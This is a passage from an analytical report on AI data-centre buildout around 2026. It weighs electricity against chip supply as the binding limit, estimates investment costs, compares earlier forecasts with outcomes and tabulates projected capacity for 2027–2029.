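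Electricity is rarely too expensive for these sites. Assuming a price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71% utilisation, as Epoch AI does, a gigawatt of servers uses about $590 million of electricity a year. That is 7% of the site's total cost, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by about 7%. OpenAI paused its British project over energy costs, but it could build elsewhere.

Getting electricity quickly matters much more than its price. At normal rents, an operator that opens a gigawatt of capacity a month late loses $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, more than a year of electricity would cost. Operators therefore have good reason to pay for gas turbines if the grid connection is slow. Turbines have become scarce too, and Patel describes people buying them just to resell them.

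Even so, very large sites have been opening quickly. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five data centres to reach one gigawatt during the year. xAI aimed to bring one of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that level in 12 months, about a third of the time it takes to build a new memory factory.

### Which limit binds where

Power is often the constraint for a particular company or site. In late 2025, Microsoft could get chips faster than buildings to put them in, so more output from TSMC would not have helped it.

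Worldwide, chips looked scarcer than electricity in 2026. The strongest evidence is that buyers took nearly twice as many Nvidia GPUs in the October quarter as a year earlier, while the company's gross margin stayed near 75%. If most buyers had nowhere to put the chips, some would probably have delayed their orders, and Nvidia would have had to cut its prices or its forecast. High rental prices are weaker evidence because they show a shortage of working chips, which could result from too few chips or too little electricity.

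A rough comparison of capacity also suggests that chips are the tighter limit. In March 2026 Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity for IT equipment that year, according to Kandek's (2026) summary, *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*. He later put the US share of new AI power at 70%, which implies about 29 gigawatts worldwide. The chips sold in 2026 need about 24 gigawatts of IT power. The margin is thin, and some of the new capacity will go to ordinary servers, so the comparison suggests only that data-centre construction wasn't far behind chip output.

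Patel estimates that China gets less than 10% of the world's new AI computing power, mainly because export controls limit what it can buy and its own factories make few advanced chips. He expects that to change from 2028, when domestic chip output could reach 5 to 10 gigawatts a year.

Money could become the main limit even if chip factories remain affordable, because buying and housing the chips costs far more. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that each gigawatt of yearly chip output requires about $6 billion of investment in factories. At that rate, raising output from 31 to 100 gigawatts a year would cost roughly $400 billion, little more than half of what the four big spenders will invest in 2026. Buying and housing 100 gigawatts of chips would cost $3.5 trillion to $6 trillion, and buyers would have to spend that every year.

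The factories are cheap by comparison, but their owners have to believe that buyers will keep raising the trillions they need. Dylan Patel says suppliers far up the chain have been slow to believe this. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines, only recently began planning for 100 machines a year by 2030.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. He expected the world's AI computing power to grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, a 2.25-fold increase each year. At that rate, the total would be about 39 million at the end of November 2026. This report's estimates are 46 million sold and 37 million running, so the forecast has been very accurate so far.

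RAND's 2025 forecast that AI will need 68 gigawatts by 2027 may prove low. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will need about 57 gigawatts, so the total for all chips sold should pass 68 gigawatts early in 2027.

Spending forecasts have tended to be too low, even over a few months. A SemiAnalysis forecast quoted in Patel's March interview put the big four's 2026 capital spending at $600 billion. By October, the four companies planned to spend about a fifth more.

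### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Patel's August forecast is the most detailed of the newer ones. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, close to the 31 that this year's chip sales imply. He then expects it to add 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. The totals below start from the 57 gigawatts needed by all chips sold up to the end of 2026, and the costs are based on $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

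| Year | Capacity added | Total at year's end | Cost of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 GW | 107 GW | $1.8–3.0 trillion |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 177 GW | $2.5–4.2 trillion |
| 2029 | 90–100 GW | 267–277 GW | $3.2–6.0 trillion |

Patel's own total for 2028 is higher, at more than 200 gigawatts. He declined to give a firm number for 2030. Another 100 gigawatts that year would bring the table's total to about 370 gigawatts, somewhat above RAND's 327.

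If a mix of GB300s and Rubins filled the 50 gigawatts expected in 2027, they would add about 70 million H100e. The world would then have bought about 120 million H100e by the end of that year, with perhaps 100 million running, which is what Dean forecast.

On this path, output grows about 47% a year from 2026 to 2029, well below the recent doubling, and Patel considers even that optimistic. He named several things that could slow growth further, including higher interest rates and moves against data centres in New York, Texas and Ohio. He also thinks the labs would have less money to bid for chips if safety concerns or regulation kept them from selling their best models.
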